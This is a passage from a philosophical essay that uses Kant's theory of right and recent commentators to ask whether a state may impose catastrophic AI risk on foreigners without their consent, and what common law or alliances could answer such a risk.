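Ordinary driving passes the test because everyone who qualifies for a licence can drive through town at a moderate speed and people can still walk to the shops. Drunk driving fails because if everyone did it, nobody could safely use the roads, including drunk drivers. The test applies to the policy, so a drunk driver fails it even if she gets home safely. Steigleder's pedestrian is not a counterexample. The test requires that she could take up driving on the same terms and would be reasonably secure if everyone else did. It does not assume that she endangers drivers as much as they endanger her.

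Now suppose that ten states each run an AI programme with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. Each programme has a 0.98 chance of not causing one, so the chance that none of the ten does is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.817. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is therefore about 18 per cent. The table shows how this total changes with the number of states, and if each programme is ten times safer.

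| States taking the risk | Total risk at 2% each | Total risk at 0.2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |

A single state that took a fresh 2 per cent risk every year for ten years would reach the same 18 per cent. Ten states would each have to stay at about 0.2 per cent to keep their combined risk at 2 per cent.

Each of the ten states can say, almost correctly, that it adds only two percentage points to the risk. The tenth adds less, about 1.7 points, because one of the others might cause the catastrophe first. If we judged each state only by what it added, gambling would look more acceptable the more states gambled. The equal-liberty test avoids this problem because it applies to the permission that all ten claim.

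The total would be different if the risks were connected. It would be 2 per cent if the ten programmes shared a hidden flaw, so that either all of them failed or none did, and 20 per cent if at most one could fail. Competition might also raise each state's risk above 2 per cent.

A government may object that very few states can build such systems, so it is unrealistic to imagine ten of them doing so. If it describes its policy as one that only a technological leader could follow, the total risk stays at two or four per cent. Kant's principle of equality counts against this move, because nobody may bind others to more than they could bind him to in return. Equality allows special permissions, such as a surgeon's permission to cut people open, but the law sets the surgeon's qualifications, and anyone who meets them may practise. A government that sets its own qualification and is the only one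 to meet it has not shown that everyone shares the liberty.

It is harder to say how much risk is too much. Even with all ten programmes running, there is an 82 per cent chance that everyone's freedom survives. A liberty seems incompatible with a common legal order if its general use has nearly a one-in-five chance of destroying that order. The claim would be much weaker if the chance were one in a hundred thousand, and the word "coexist" doesn't specify the level of risk at which the claim stops being true. Someone has to set the permitted level, and who may do so is a separate question (section 4).

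The test is also more reliable for ruling out risks than for approving them. The farmer's country may be formally free to build advanced AI, but that freedom is worth little to her if the country lacks the chips and the money. If everyone bears the danger but only rich countries can ever use the liberty, showing that all could hold it together does not show that the arrangement is fair.

### Whether the argument is circular

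Laura Valentini, in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*, doubts that Ripstein's conception of freedom can settle questions like these. Ripstein bases all other rights on the right to freedom, which he understands as independence of other people's wills. A person is independent when she can use her own means for her own purposes without others hindering her. But her own means are the ones she has a right to, so the right to freedom is a right to use whatever she has a right to use, and nobody can apply it without already knowing what her rights are.

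Police who stop a thief keep him from using his tools as he intends. Most people would say this respects his right to freedom, but only because they already assume that the goods belong to someone else. Without that assumption, the thief and the police each hinder someone, and no law could leave everyone unhindered. Valentini adds that Ripstein's definition has the strange result that a man whom the state justly imprisons has lost no freedom.

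The same problem arises for the farmer. She says that the AI programme violates her freedom because she has a right not to bear the risk. If the government asks what the basis of that right is and she answers that it follows from her freedom, her argument is circular. The test of equal liberty does not solve the problem, because we cannot tell whether two liberties are compatible until we know how much security her liberty includes.

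In *The Right to Freedom*, Love (2025) gives the best recent reply, which distinguishes a moral idea of freedom from a moralised one. A moralised definition takes its limits from a separate theory of rights and is then used to support that same theory. Love thinks Kant borrows no such limits. Kant begins with people's capacity to choose their own ends, holds that others must respect it, and defines freedom as the relationship in which they do. Each person has the right to direct her own will and nobody else's, so a ban on assault takes away nothing that the attacker was entitled to. As for the prisoner, Love says that Kant meant to define only the kind of freedom to which people have a right, not every kind.

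This reply works best for the central cases. Murder destroys a person's capacity to choose, so we don't need a list of property rights to see that it is incompatible with her freedom. Wright, who also finds Ripstein's account circular, grants that a right to one's own body may partly limit the problem. The farmer fears death, so her claim about the kind of harm the government risked is strong, but her claim about how large a chance of it she must tolerate is weaker. Love accepts that the innate right leaves many details open and that people must settle them together through democratic lawmaking, as they settle which side of the road to drive on. The permitted level of risk looks like one of those details, at least within some range. So Valentini's objection does not defeat the farmer's claim, but it shows that nobody can deduce a figure such as 2 per cent from the idea of freedom alone.

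Valentini's own remedy is to treat freedom as something people can have more or less of, and to argue openly about how much each person should get. A safe life would then be one of the goods that a just order distributes. This would make numbers easier to discuss, but the theory would lose what made Kant's distinctive, because a government could offer the farmer more freedom elsewhere in exchange for the danger.

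### Risks that nobody can undo or escape

Each of these theories has different implications for a global catastrophe than for a car accident. Ripstein's private law applies mainly after an injury, when the victim sues and the court orders the wrongdoer to compensate for the loss. After a large enough catastrophe there might be no court, no solvent defendant and perhaps no plaintiff, so any protection the farmer gets must come beforehand, from a standard of care. Ripstein's limits on how lawmakers may set that standard would still help her, because lawmakers could not justify lower safety requirements by arguing that AI will make the world richer.

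Steigleder, the strictest, accepts three justifications for imposing an otherwise prohibited risk, and the racing government would struggle to meet any of them. The first is the informed and voluntary consent of the people affected, which nobody could obtain from 8.2 billion people. The second is the protection of someone's more important rights, which applies only in emergencies and not to a permanent practice. The third covers practices that society cannot avoid without facing greater dangers, such as criminal courts, which sometimes convict the innocent. Such a practice must leave everyone's rights better protected than they would otherwise be, and the community must support those harmed when it goes wrong, which it could not do if it were itself destroyed.

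Steigleder also says that it may be right to take too many precautions against catastrophic risks rather than too few, unless the precautions carry catastrophic risks of their own. A government will appeal to that exception if it believes that slowing down would let its rival build something worse (section 6).

Oberdiek's theory is hard to apply when a risk can't be avoided. A person can walk around a trap, but the farmer would face the same danger whether she ploughed her field, stayed in bed or emigrated. One could say that the government has made all her options less safe, which would be as bad as a risk can be, or that her options compare with one another just as they did before. The first reading fits Oberdiek better because he counts safe options rather than ranking them. But applying it still depends on whether a life with an extra one-in-fifty chance of sudden death counts as safe.

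For Maheshwari and Nyholm, paying the farmer would not be enough, because she would still depend on the government's decisions without having any control over them. As far as domination goes, a fairly large risk that the people exposed to it had a real part in approving could therefore be less objectionable than a tiny one that a government imposed on its own authority. Anyone who also cares about people's survival will want to limit the size of the risk too.

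A Kantian can add a reason why irreversible risks are special, though this again is a reconstruction. A settler's claim to land is only provisional, so if he fences off too much, he can give some of it back once courts are established. If a government takes a risk that ends up destroying the people who would have formed a common legal order, nobody will ever be able to correct its decision. The government would have made a final decision for everyone when it was entitled, at most, to make a provisional one.

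## Whether a state's authority over its citizens extends to risks for foreigners

The racing government will say that someone has to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, and that its citizens elected it to make such decisions. It already sets speed limits and licenses nuclear power stations, and few people doubt its authority to do so. The farmer will answer that she is not one of those citizens. Kant's reasons for thinking that this matters are in his account of how someone can come to own a field.

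### How a settler comes to own a field

If a settler fences off a field that nobody owns, anyone who drags him off it wrongs him by laying hands on his body. If he owned the field, everyone would have a duty to keep off it even when he was a hundred miles away. Nobody had that duty before he built the fence, and Kant asks how one man's decision could create it.

In §8 of the *Doctrine of Right* (6:255–256), Kant argues that a settler cannot bind others just by declaring a field his. The declaration commits him to respecting their possessions too, because a duty of this kind has to come from a rule that covers everyone. But neither he nor the others can guarantee that they will keep to the rule, and if his word alone could compel them, they would not be free. Kant concludes that only a common will with power behind it can bind everyone. People live under such a will in what he calls the civil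 condition, where the same public laws apply to all.

In §9 Kant considers what would follow if everyone else wanted the settler to give up his field. He says their will would still be unilateral, despite their numbers, and would have as little authority to deny the claim as the settler has to assert it. By the same reasoning, if every other country voted to let a government run a dangerous AI programme, the vote alone would not bind the farmer, nor would her refusal bind those countries. If each of 8.2 billion people had a veto, any one of them could block everyone else's plans.

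In §14 (6:263) Kant says that a bilateral will, or any other particular will, cannot put everyone under an obligation that they did not already have. Two settlers who agree on a boundary bind each other, but not a shepherd who wants to graze his flock there. By the same reasoning, a treaty between the United States and China on how much AI risk each could take would bind those two states, but would not oblige a farmer in a third country to accept that risk.

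Only an omnilateral will could bind a foreigner, and Kant calls this will a priori. He means that people must think of themselves as united in it because they cannot avoid affecting one another, whether or not they happen to agree. In §13 he traces this to the shape of the earth. On an infinite plane people could have scattered and never met, but on a globe they cannot avoid each other forever.

Although the settler's right is only provisional until a common law exists, he may use force against people who disturb him and refuse to join him under common laws (§15). Kant adds that unless the original contract, the agreement by which we can imagine a people forming a state, extends to the whole human race, what anyone acquires under it remains provisional. Prussian law could settle which Prussian owned a field, but not finally for all mankind. A state is in much the same position in relation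 to outsiders as the settler.

Section 46 (6:313–314) clarifies what the common will adds. Someone who decides for another person may always do him wrong. This cannot happen when all decide the same thing for all, since nobody wrongs a person who consents. Kant concludes that only the united will of the people has the power to make laws. His reasoning works only where the people who decide must also live with the decision, so it doesn't show that an elected legislature can do no wrong. If Americans voted unanimously to accept a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe, no American could complain, but the farmer could, because others would have decided for her.

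Kant denied the vote to servants, apprentices and all women, whom he called passive citizens. A government racing to build AI might therefore ask why a foreign farmer can't belong to the united will without a vote, if a Prussian housemaid could. But Kant required the laws to respect passive citizens' natural freedom and equality, and to let them work their way up to active citizenship, though he never explained how a woman could do so. The housemaid was also protected by the state whose laws she obeyed. The racing government gives the farmer no such protection and no route to a vote.

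### Three defects in the state of nature

In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein finds three separate reasons in Kant why people need common institutions.

One problem, the settler's, is unilateral action. The philosopher A. John Simmons objects that people change one another's duties on their own initiative all the time. Someone who starts practising her serve on a public tennis court obliges others to stay off it, and someone who buys a rare stamp frustrates the collectors who were saving for it. Ripstein replies that the tennis player relies on a public authority, which made the court public and set rules for using it. The stamp buyer disappoints the collectors but puts them under no new duty, because they already had to leave the stamp alone when it belonged to the dealer.

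Another defect is the lack of assurance. Suppose everyone agrees about who owns what, but nobody enforces property rights. A man with guard dogs can take his neighbour's tools, knowing that she cannot take his. If she respects his property anyway, she lets him use her for his own purposes. Thomas Hobbes worried that in such conditions it would be foolish to be the first to keep an agreement. On Ripstein's reading, Kant instead makes the moral point that the man has no right to demand restraint from her when he offers none himself.

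Rights are also indeterminate. Two honest neighbours may disagree about where a boundary runs, and they could also disagree about how to apply any rule meant to settle it. Ripstein extends this point to accidents. If people only had to try their best not to injure others, a clumsy person's neighbours would be only as safe as his best efforts made them. He and his neighbours need an objective standard of care, which neither side may set alone.

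The remedies are a legislature, an executive and a court, each of which needs the other two. Ripstein stresses Kant's remark that people would need these institutions even if everyone were good and law-abiding (6:312).

### From property to risk

Kant did not apply this argument to risk. A reconstruction might run as follows:

1. A government that claims a right to run a dangerous AI programme claims that people abroad may not stop it.
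2. If it had no such right, they would be entitled to stop it, because it exposes them to more danger than a liberty that everyone could share would allow (section 3).
3. The government therefore claims to change, by its own decision, what people abroad have to put up with.
4. No particular will can do this, whether it belongs to one state, to two, or to everyone except the people affected.
5. Only a will that includes the people affected could give the government the right it claims.

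The fourth step is Kant's own, from §§9 and 14, and the others apply it to a new subject.

The government might object to the first step. The settler orders other people off his field, but the government asks nothing of the farmer, who can go on ploughing as before. The government seems more like the stamp buyer, who changes other people's circumstances without changing their duties.

If the government says only that it is strong enough to go ahead, it claims no authority for the Kantian to refute. If it says that it has a right to go ahead, it implies that the farmer's country must not interfere with the government's data centres, since for Kant a right includes the authority to compel others to respect it. The stamp buyer could acquire his right without taking anything from the disappointed collectors because none of them had a right to the stamp, whereas the farmer does have a right to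 her own body. The comparison would be fair only if the programme added no more danger than an ordinary factory, so much of the argument depends on the second step.

In §15 Kant says that a people may decide how to live on its territory, provided that it keeps within its own borders. Herders, for example, may certainly resist a tribe of hunters who want to tell them how to use their land. A government could cite this passage to defend data centres on its own soil, but an AI programme that might kill people on other continents fails Kant's condition because its effects are not kept within the state's borders.

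A more serious doubt is that Kant's argument concerns property, such as fields and horses, while a catastrophe threatens people. Ripstein explains that, unlike a right to property, the right to one's own person is not provisional, because nobody has to acquire her own body. No act establishes the right, so having it puts nobody under a new duty. Since a person is never separated from her body, she can enforce the right simply by keeping others away from her.

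This makes the farmer's case stronger than the case against the settler. Kant lets the settler act first because land that nobody could claim would be of no use to anyone. No similar reason allows a government to put other people's safety at risk. Nor is a government excused because it lacks assurance that its rivals will hold back, which is a reason governments often give (section 6). On Ripstein's reading, a man may refuse to respect his neighbours' goods until they agree to respect his, but he may not injure them, let alone a stranger, while he waits for an agreement.

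Even if the government wrongs the farmer that directly, by endangering her life, she still needs an omnilateral will, because the right to one's own body has uncertain limits. Ripstein describes someone who shouts and startles a person standing on the edge of a cliff. He has not touched her, and counting the molecules of air he pushed towards her would not settle whether he wronged her. In a state of nature, two people can also attack each other in honest self-defence, with no judge to decide which of them was the aggressor. People have a right to their bodies without any common law, but they need common law to fix its limits. This need is especially great for risk, because almost everything people do puts someone in slight danger.

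Applying the property argument to risk therefore gives different results for large and small risks. If a programme clearly fails the test of equal liberty (section 3), the government wrongs the farmer directly, and this can be recognised without a world legislature. Where reasonable people could disagree about the permitted level of risk, the government may have chosen a sensible limit, but it is at fault for setting that limit alone and judging its own compliance. Its decision is therefore provisional, like the settler's claim.

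### What citizens can consent to

In his discussion of war, Kant did write about governments that put people in mortal danger. He begins §55 (6:344–346) with an argument he thinks a mere lawyer might offer. According to this argument, people may eat potatoes and slaughter chickens because these exist in such numbers only through human work. Most of a sovereign's subjects likewise owe their existence to the state that protects them, so he may lead them to war as he would to a hunt. Kant replies that this argument may apply to animals but not to citizens, who have a share in making the laws. They must consent through their representatives, both to war in general and to "every separate declaration of war".

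So even at home, the general mandate a government gains by winning an election is not enough. Kant wants the people's representatives to decide again each time the government proposes to expose citizens to so much danger. An AI programme is not a war, but Kant describes what citizens face in war as "hazard and danger", and a gamble on a catastrophe would expose them to that as well. When the American Secretary of War accepted "the risks of imperfect alignment" in his memorandum, he was not reporting a vote of the people's representatives. He could reply that Congress funds his department and could stop him, but Kant requires their consent to the particular undertaking, and Congress's silence is weak evidence that it has consented.

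Kant's division of the subject shows that citizens' consent does not settle what their state may do to foreigners. In §55 he asks what a state may do to its own subjects when it goes to war. In §56 he asks what it may do to a hostile state, and there he looks for a different kind of reason, such as an injury or a threat. A republic whose citizens vote unanimously to invade a neighbour satisfies §55, but that vote alone gives it no right to invade. The farmer's country has neither injured nor threatened the racing government, so §56 gives that government no case against her.

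Kant also expected that requiring citizens' consent would make states more reluctant to go to war. In the First Definitive Article of *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:350–351), he requires every state to have a republican constitution, partly because citizens who would have to fight a war, pay for it and repair the damage would hesitate to start one. By contrast, a prince who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunts when he goes to war, so he can start one as casually as he would hold a party.

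This check would be weaker for AI, but it would not fail completely. If a catastrophe threatened everyone equally, an American voter would run the same personal risk as the farmer, and knowing this would give her strong reason to be careful. But she also stands to gain more than the farmer from her country's lead. Suppose she values those gains enough to accept a one-in-1,000 chance of death, while the farmer's benefits would justify only one in 10,000. If the actual chance is one in 2,000, the voter has good reason to support the programme and the farmer to oppose it. Nearly all the people exposed would be foreigners (section 2), so the voters' position towards them would resemble the prince's, except that the voters would share the consequences.

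### Whether the common will needs institutions

An official might accept that only an omnilateral will can authorise the risk, and then claim to be following it. Nobody ever signed the original contract, which Kant describes in §47 as an idea by which we can understand what makes a state rightful. In an essay of 1793 he tells lawmakers to ask whether a whole people could possibly agree to a law (8:297). The official could ask whether all of humanity could agree to the AI programme, decide that it could because AI may cure terrible diseases, and go ahead.

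Ripstein answers that people may not force someone into an arrangement on the ground that she would have agreed to it, when she has not. George Pavlakos, a legal philosopher in Glasgow, goes further in *Democratic Law in the State of Nature*, a June 2026 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He distinguishes two ways of arriving at a rule. In ethics, a person takes others into account but asks by herself whether she could will her policy as a law for everyone. In matters of Right, the others have to be joint authors of the rule, so it is not enough for an official to imagine what everyone would accept.

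Pavlakos thinks that joint authorship precedes the state, because people are already joint lawgivers wherever their freedom has to fit together, even if they are only steering round each other in a shared space. On his view, institutions make this relation stable and definite but do not create it. Similarly, a chapter in Brecher and Hirsch's *External Freedom and Kantian Legal Philosophy* (2025) argues that legal relations can come before legal institutions. One of its examples is the British case of Ms Donoghue, who drank contaminated ginger beer. No earlier legal rule settled what the manufacturer owed her, so the judges had to look at the relation between them.

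If this is right, the government cannot tell the farmer that no law connects them. She is one of the people who must make the rule, whether or not they share a parliament. Joint authorship establishes whose will counts, but people still need a procedure for setting a permitted level of risk. People who share a pavement can adjust to one another, while the farmer cannot make the government adjust to her. Pavlakos's main example of a jointly authored rule is a traffic light, which a public authority had to install, and Ms Donoghue could go to court.

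The procedure also has to be of the right kind, since, as Pavlakos points out, a lottery could give everyone equal input and still fall short of democratic lawmaking. If countries drew lots for the right to set the world's level of AI risk, the farmer's country would have a fair chance of winning, but if it lost, another country would still be deciding her level of risk for her.

Elijah (2025), in *Kantian-Republicanism*, explains the common will through representation, an idea he traces to Hobbes. On his reading of Kant, the state is its citizens' agent, so when it makes laws for them, they are making laws for themselves. This would explain how ordinary officials can bind other people. Elijah finds the theory coherent but rejects it because it relies on "noumenal" consent, which people supposedly give as rational beings rather than at any moment of their actual lives. He wants to combine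 Kant's theory with real popular control.

The racing government has a weak claim to act for the farmer on either view. She has no control over it, so on Elijah's own theory it cannot be her agent. If noumenal consent were enough, it could claim that she had authorised it as a rational being. But its rival and her own government could claim the same, and she cannot have appointed all three to decide the same question for her.

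These writers disagree more about what would authorise the risk than about whether the government may authorise it alone. A rule might have authority without a world legislature, if Pavlakos is right, provided the people exposed to the risk had actually helped to make it. If Ripstein's three institutions are necessary, any permission that states could agree on in 2026 would be provisional (section 8). Kant's demand in §8 for a common will backed by power supports Ripstein's view. But Kant is reluctant to give a federation of states coercive power, so it is hard to see where such a will would come from.

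### Whether states are any less unilateral

Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, doubt that a state has an omnilateral will even at home, because a small group makes the laws for everyone else and can change them from one day to the next. The philosopher Billy Christmas had already argued that founding a state is as unilateral as fencing off a field. Slenzok and Trzcionka think private arbitrators would come closer to Kant's ideal, because their rulings would bind only the people who chose those arbitrators and would spread only as other arbitrators adopted them. They conclude that people have a duty to stay in the state of nature unless experience gives strong reasons against it.

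They also argue that provisional property is a contradiction. If one person has a right to a field, others have a duty to keep off it. But Kant, as they quote him, writes that nobody in a state of nature has to keep off what another person possesses. In that case nobody has property there, so the need to protect property cannot oblige anyone to form a state.

Their quotation leaves out the end of the sentence in §42, where Kant says that nobody has this duty unless the other person guarantees to respect his possessions in return. A conditional duty is still a duty of a kind, just as an agreement to pay on delivery is still an agreement. In §15 Kant also condemns Europeans for taking land by force or deceptive purchase from peoples in America, southern Africa and Australia, although no common law protected those peoples. Slenzok and Trzcionka admit that his remarks on colonialism suggest that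 property can exist before the state. Provisional rights therefore seem to have some force, though only weak force.

Even if Slenzok and Trzcionka were right, their argument would do little to weaken the farmer's position. They keep Kant's premise that one person's will cannot bind another and use it against governments. If a state cannot speak for all its own citizens, it has even less claim to speak for foreigners. Their argument does cast doubt on the last step of the Kantian case, the duty to build common institutions, because it leaves open whether a world without such institutions might be freer.

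Slenzok and Trzcionka allow one exception that the government might try to use. Once enough people in a territory have accepted a convention, such as driving on the right, a newcomer who prefers the left has to follow it. But people have not accepted any convention about how large a chance of an AI catastrophe a state may take. Slenzok and Trzcionka also point out that states, which have no common government, already live in the kind of anarchy the two recommend. The AI race gives some reason to doubt that such anarchy works well, although competing arbitrators might behave better than competing armies.

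### Carbon emissions

Someone might object that this argument rules out far too much. A coal-fired power station in Poland slightly raises the chance of a flood in Bangladesh, and no Bangladeshi voted for it. If a state cannot authorise risks to foreigners, every state seems to wrong the rest of the world by letting its people drive, keep cattle or heat their homes.

But under Kant's argument, some acts are permissible even without omnilateral authority. He regards all property as provisional for now, yet he does not require anyone to stop farming. By extension, people may provisionally take risks that pass the test of equal liberty. Burning a modest amount of fuel passes because everyone could do it. The world's average is a little under five tonnes of carbon dioxide per person a year from fossil fuels, while the American average is about 14. If everyone emitted as much as Americans do,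 the total would roughly triple.

So some emissions are wrong under this argument. A rich state has no authority to let its people emit at a rate that the rest of the world could not share, or to decide by itself what a fair share would be. The objection is mainly to the state's policy, which covers millions of cars, rather than to any one driver. A Kantian should accept this result. Many people who have never read Kant believe something similar, and it would be odd if the theory applied to one government's gamble with foreigners' lives but not to another's.

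Emissions still differ from the AI programme in two ways. Nobody can live without causing some emissions, and Kant thinks that people have a right to be wherever nature or chance has put them (§13), whereas people lived without advanced AI until the last few years. Emissions also do most of their damage over decades, so a state that has emitted too much can cut back and compensate some of the victims, while people who had lost control to an AI system might never regain it.

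That contrast is partly one of degree, because rising seas can also destroy an island nation for good. The islanders do, however, have a forum in which to object, the UN climate convention of 1992. Nearly every state has joined it, and the smallest countries take part alongside the largest emitters. The convention is not an omnilateral will, since members can leave and nobody can force them to cut emissions. But unlike the racing government, a state that takes part and keeps its commitments there is not deciding entirely alone.

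## The absence of common law between states as an injury in itself

In Kant's view, a state that remains in a lawless relation with its neighbours already injures them. The racing government and the farmer's country are in such a relation, because no parliament has authority over both and no court can settle what either owes the other. The government can point out that it has broken no law in its dealings with the farmer's country, but Kant counts the absence of shared law against it.

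### A neighbour who gives no guarantee

At the start of the Second Section of *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:348–349), Kant writes that people who live side by side without common law are in a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because fighting could start at any time. I can ask my neighbour for a guarantee of peace, but he can give one only under a law that binds us both. If he gives none, I may treat him as an enemy.

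Kant defends this conclusion in a footnote. He accepts the common view that I may act with hostility only towards someone who has already harmed me, provided that we both live under the same authorities, since by accepting them each of us has given the other security. A neighbour in a state of nature takes that security away just by being near me. He injures me by the lawlessness of his condition (*statu iniusto*), even though he has done nothing to me (*facto*), and this lawlessness makes him "a constant threat to me" (*Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant 2022). I may therefore require him either to enter a lawful condition with me or to leave my neighbourhood.

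Suppose two families settle in a valley far from any court, and the head of one stores barrels of gunpowder beside the fence. He is friendly and has never threatened anyone. The neighbors ask him to agree to rules for storing the powder and to let a third person settle disputes, but he answers that he is careful enough. If Kant's reasoning covers this case, the neighbors have a complaint even if he really is careful and nothing has exploded.

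Kant's argument does not obviously extend to accidents, because he writes about the threat of hostilities, and neither the man with the gunpowder nor the racing government wishes anyone harm. Extending it is a reconstruction, and the best reason for doing so comes from §44 of the *Doctrine of Right* (6:312). Kant says there that without public law even well-disposed people and states can never be safe from one another's violence, because each does what seems right and good to it, whatever the others think. Capps and Rivers (2011), in *Kant's Concept of International Law*, argue that he uses "violence" in a technical sense, even where he sounds like Hobbes. A government that studies the odds honestly and then risks the farmer's life is doing what seems right and good to it.

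### When nobody can move away

Kant bases the three definitive articles of his peace plan on the premise that all who can influence one another must share some civil constitution. At the end of the footnote, he adds that there would still be a state of war if only one party could physically affect the other and the two shared no law. So the farmer's country is included, even though the racing government's AI could devastate it and it can do almost nothing in return. In §41 Kant extends the duty to enter a lawful condition to everyone who might come into relations of right with others, even involuntarily. This includes the farmer, who never sought any dealings with an AI company.

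The number of people the premise covers depends on technology. In 1795 a Prussian could easily affect a Pole but could hardly affect a Tibetan. Long before advanced AI, nuclear missiles had put nearly everyone within reach of a few governments. Grewal notes in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* that the danger of thermonuclear rivalry led several writers to call for a global Leviathan, Hobbes's name for a sovereign strong enough to keep everyone at peace. AI makes the lack of common law worse in one respect. A government can hope to deter its enemies from launching a missile because a launch requires a decision, but deterrence cannot prevent accidents, and even a state that wanted only to live in peace could lose control of an AI system.

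In his footnote, Kant gives the threatening neighbour a choice between living under common law and moving away. He also treats withdrawal as a real alternative in the introduction to the *Doctrine of Right*, where he adapts rules from the Roman jurist Ulpian. Under one rule, people must wrong nobody, even if they have to avoid all society. Under another, if they cannot avoid society, they must enter one in which what belongs to each person is secure. A state that endangers the whole planet with AI cannot move away from those it threatens, so it seems to be left with only the duty to enter such a society.

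This conclusion is too quick. Moving away helps me because my neighbour can then no longer reach me, and a government could put others out of its reach without moving. It could end the dangerous programme, or keep it so limited that a failure could not spread. The man in the valley can accept the rules or get rid of his gunpowder. On this reconstruction, the farmer's country may tell the government either to put its programme under a law they share or to stop running a programme that can reach the farmer.

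A common law limited to AI is a more modest demand than world government, and easier to defend. It would not satisfy Kant, though, because his premise covers every way in which people can affect one another. A state without AI could still invade its neighbours. Kant argued in 1795 that states had a duty to leave their lawless condition, and his argument would still apply if AI development stopped.

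### No wrong to each other, yet wrong in the highest degree

In the peace essay of 1795, Kant holds that a lawless neighbour injures me by his condition alone. Two passages he published two years later in the *Doctrine of Right* seem to contradict this. In §42 (6:307–308) he says that people who intend to remain in lawless freedom do one another no wrong at all when they fight, because whatever holds for one holds equally for the other, as if they had agreed on it. In §54 (6:344) he says much the same about states at war. Yet in both places he adds that remaining in this condition is wrong in the highest degree.

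Kant gives his example in a footnote to §42. A commander takes a fortress after promising the garrison safe passage, then mistreats the soldiers as they march out. If the other side later does the same to his own men, he cannot complain. But Kant says both sides have done wrong in the highest degree, because they deprive the concept of right of all validity and hand everything over to violence. He distinguishes what is only formally wrong from what is also materially wrong. A material wrong has a particular victim, who can complain of it. People who commit a merely formal wrong, as both sides do here, give one another no grounds for complaint, but they help to make rights in general worthless.

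The same reasoning applies to an AI race. If the United States and China each refuse any common limit and speed up, neither can accuse the other of wronging it, because each claims the same licence for itself. But together they keep the world in a condition where the strongest decide how much danger everyone lives with.

The two works are consistent if whether a wrong occurs depends on what the injured party wanted. In the footnote of 1795, I have asked my neighbour for a guarantee and he has not given one. In §42 neither party asks for one, because both intend to stay as they are, and Kant says they do each other no wrong "so long as" they have this intention. In §54 he says that no real wrong is done to anyone, without repeating the condition. He may have been abbreviating the earlier passage, but if he meant the sentence to stand without the condition, the two works conflict.

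### Whether bystanders have a complaint

When one officer kills another in a duel, Kant declines to call it murder because they fight openly and both have consented, though he thinks the killing deserves punishment. If the officers fight in a street and a stray bullet goes through a woman's window, their consent may explain why neither has wronged the other, but she never consented. A state is in her position if it has openly asked the racing governments to accept common rules and has offered to be bound by them itself. Nobody can treat such a state as having agreed to lawlessness.

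Kant comes close to this conclusion in a passage about public debt. His fourth preliminary article (8:345–346) forbids states to borrow for their rivalries abroad. He says that easy credit lets a government build up a war chest larger than the wealth of all other states combined, and that the government will eventually go bankrupt and cause undeserved losses to many other states. He calls this a public injury to those states and says they may at least form alliances against the borrower.

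The AI race resembles the state borrowing that Kant condemns, since governments are again seeking power over their rivals by means that could ruin bystanders. The states that a bankruptcy would harm share no common law with the borrower, yet Kant still says that the borrower injures them. But he regards the bankruptcy as inevitable, while an AI catastrophe is only possible, so the comparison needs the earlier argument that creating a large enough risk is itself a wrong (section 3).

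A passage in §60 (6:349) also supports the bystanders. Kant defines an unjust enemy as a state whose publicly expressed will, in words or deeds, reveals a maxim that would make peace impossible if every state followed it. His example is breaking treaties, which he thinks threatens the freedom of all nations. They may therefore unite to take away the offender's power to do it, though they may not divide up its territory. A state that announced it would never accept any common law on AI, whatever others offered, would seem to fit the definition. Neither superpower has gone that far. Kratsios warned the Security Council against global governance of AI, but his government made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

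There is a good case against the bystanders too. In the peace essay, Kant says neither side in a war can call the other an unjust enemy, because only a judge could decide that. The farmer's country has no judge either. It says it would accept common law, but both superpowers might say the same, each on terms it would write itself. A country with no AI programme also gives up very little by offering to limit one. If every state that called itself willing could claim an injury, each would be judging its own case, which is what made the state of nature defective.

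A deeper difficulty is that Kant's own theory seems to give the farmer's country no right to have the racing government enter a union with it. Kant holds that having a right is the same thing as being entitled to compel others to respect it (section 1), but he also denies that states may force one another into a union.

This last argument refutes the claim that the farmer's country has a right to have the government join a union. The country might still have a right not to be endangered, which the government could respect either by accepting common law or by removing the danger. Kant's remarks on debt and on unjust enemies suggest ways to press that claim without forcing anyone into a union, such as an alliance of the threatened states. Section 6 discusses whether those states may also strike first.

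The worry that any state can claim to be willing is easier to answer. By the standard of the reciprocal guarantee in §42 (section 4), a state is willing to accept law only if it offers something that would bind it too. For example, it could open its own data centres to inspection or accept an arbitrator who might rule against it. A country that demanded limits on American companies but refused any for its own would be a smaller competitor in the race, and its complaint would be no better than those the superpowers have against each other.

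The lack of a judge limits what a willing state can claim. Where reasonable people could disagree about the level of risk, its complaint about that risk is as provisional as the racing government's decision (section 4). Its complaint about being left out is more secure, because nobody needs a judge to establish that the racing governments never consulted it.

The farmer cannot offer anyone an inspection treaty. But in §53 Kant says that the right of nations also covers the relation of individuals in one state to another state as a whole, so her interests are partly separate from her government's. If her government joined the race, it would lose its complaint against the others. It is much less clear that she would lose hers, since Kant requires citizens' consent even to the dangers their own state imposes on them. She may also have a claim as a member of the world community (section 7).

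### Why states may not be forced into a union

In the Second Definitive Article, Kant says that each state can and should demand, for its own security, that others join it under a constitution resembling a civil one. But he denies that states may use force to obtain this, although individuals may. He explains briefly that states already have a lawful constitution within their borders, so they have outgrown the stage at which others could coerce them into a wider one according to those others' ideas of right (8:355–356).

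Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* gives the most developed account of what Kant meant. She explains that Kant counts it as progress when a strong man forces scattered individuals to live under his laws, even if he is a despot, because they had no public law before. States already have public law within their borders. If the strongest state forced the others into a federation, it would set the terms, and it might destroy the institutions through which the citizens of a small republic govern themselves.

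Kleingeld thinks Kant opposes forcing states into a federation mainly because citizens make their laws together through their state, so anyone who forces the state into a union overrides them. If this danger were his main reason, he would have to approve of free republics forcing a dictatorship into a well-run federation, and he does not. People who hate their dictator may still not want to join their rescuers' federation. In *Kant's theory of peace* she compares such a rescue to a government that ends an abusive marriage and then marries the victim to someone it considers decent. She also cites Kant's drafts (23:168), which say that states may resist being forced in because public right already exists within them. On her reading, states still have a duty to work towards a world federation with coercive powers, but they must join it voluntarily.

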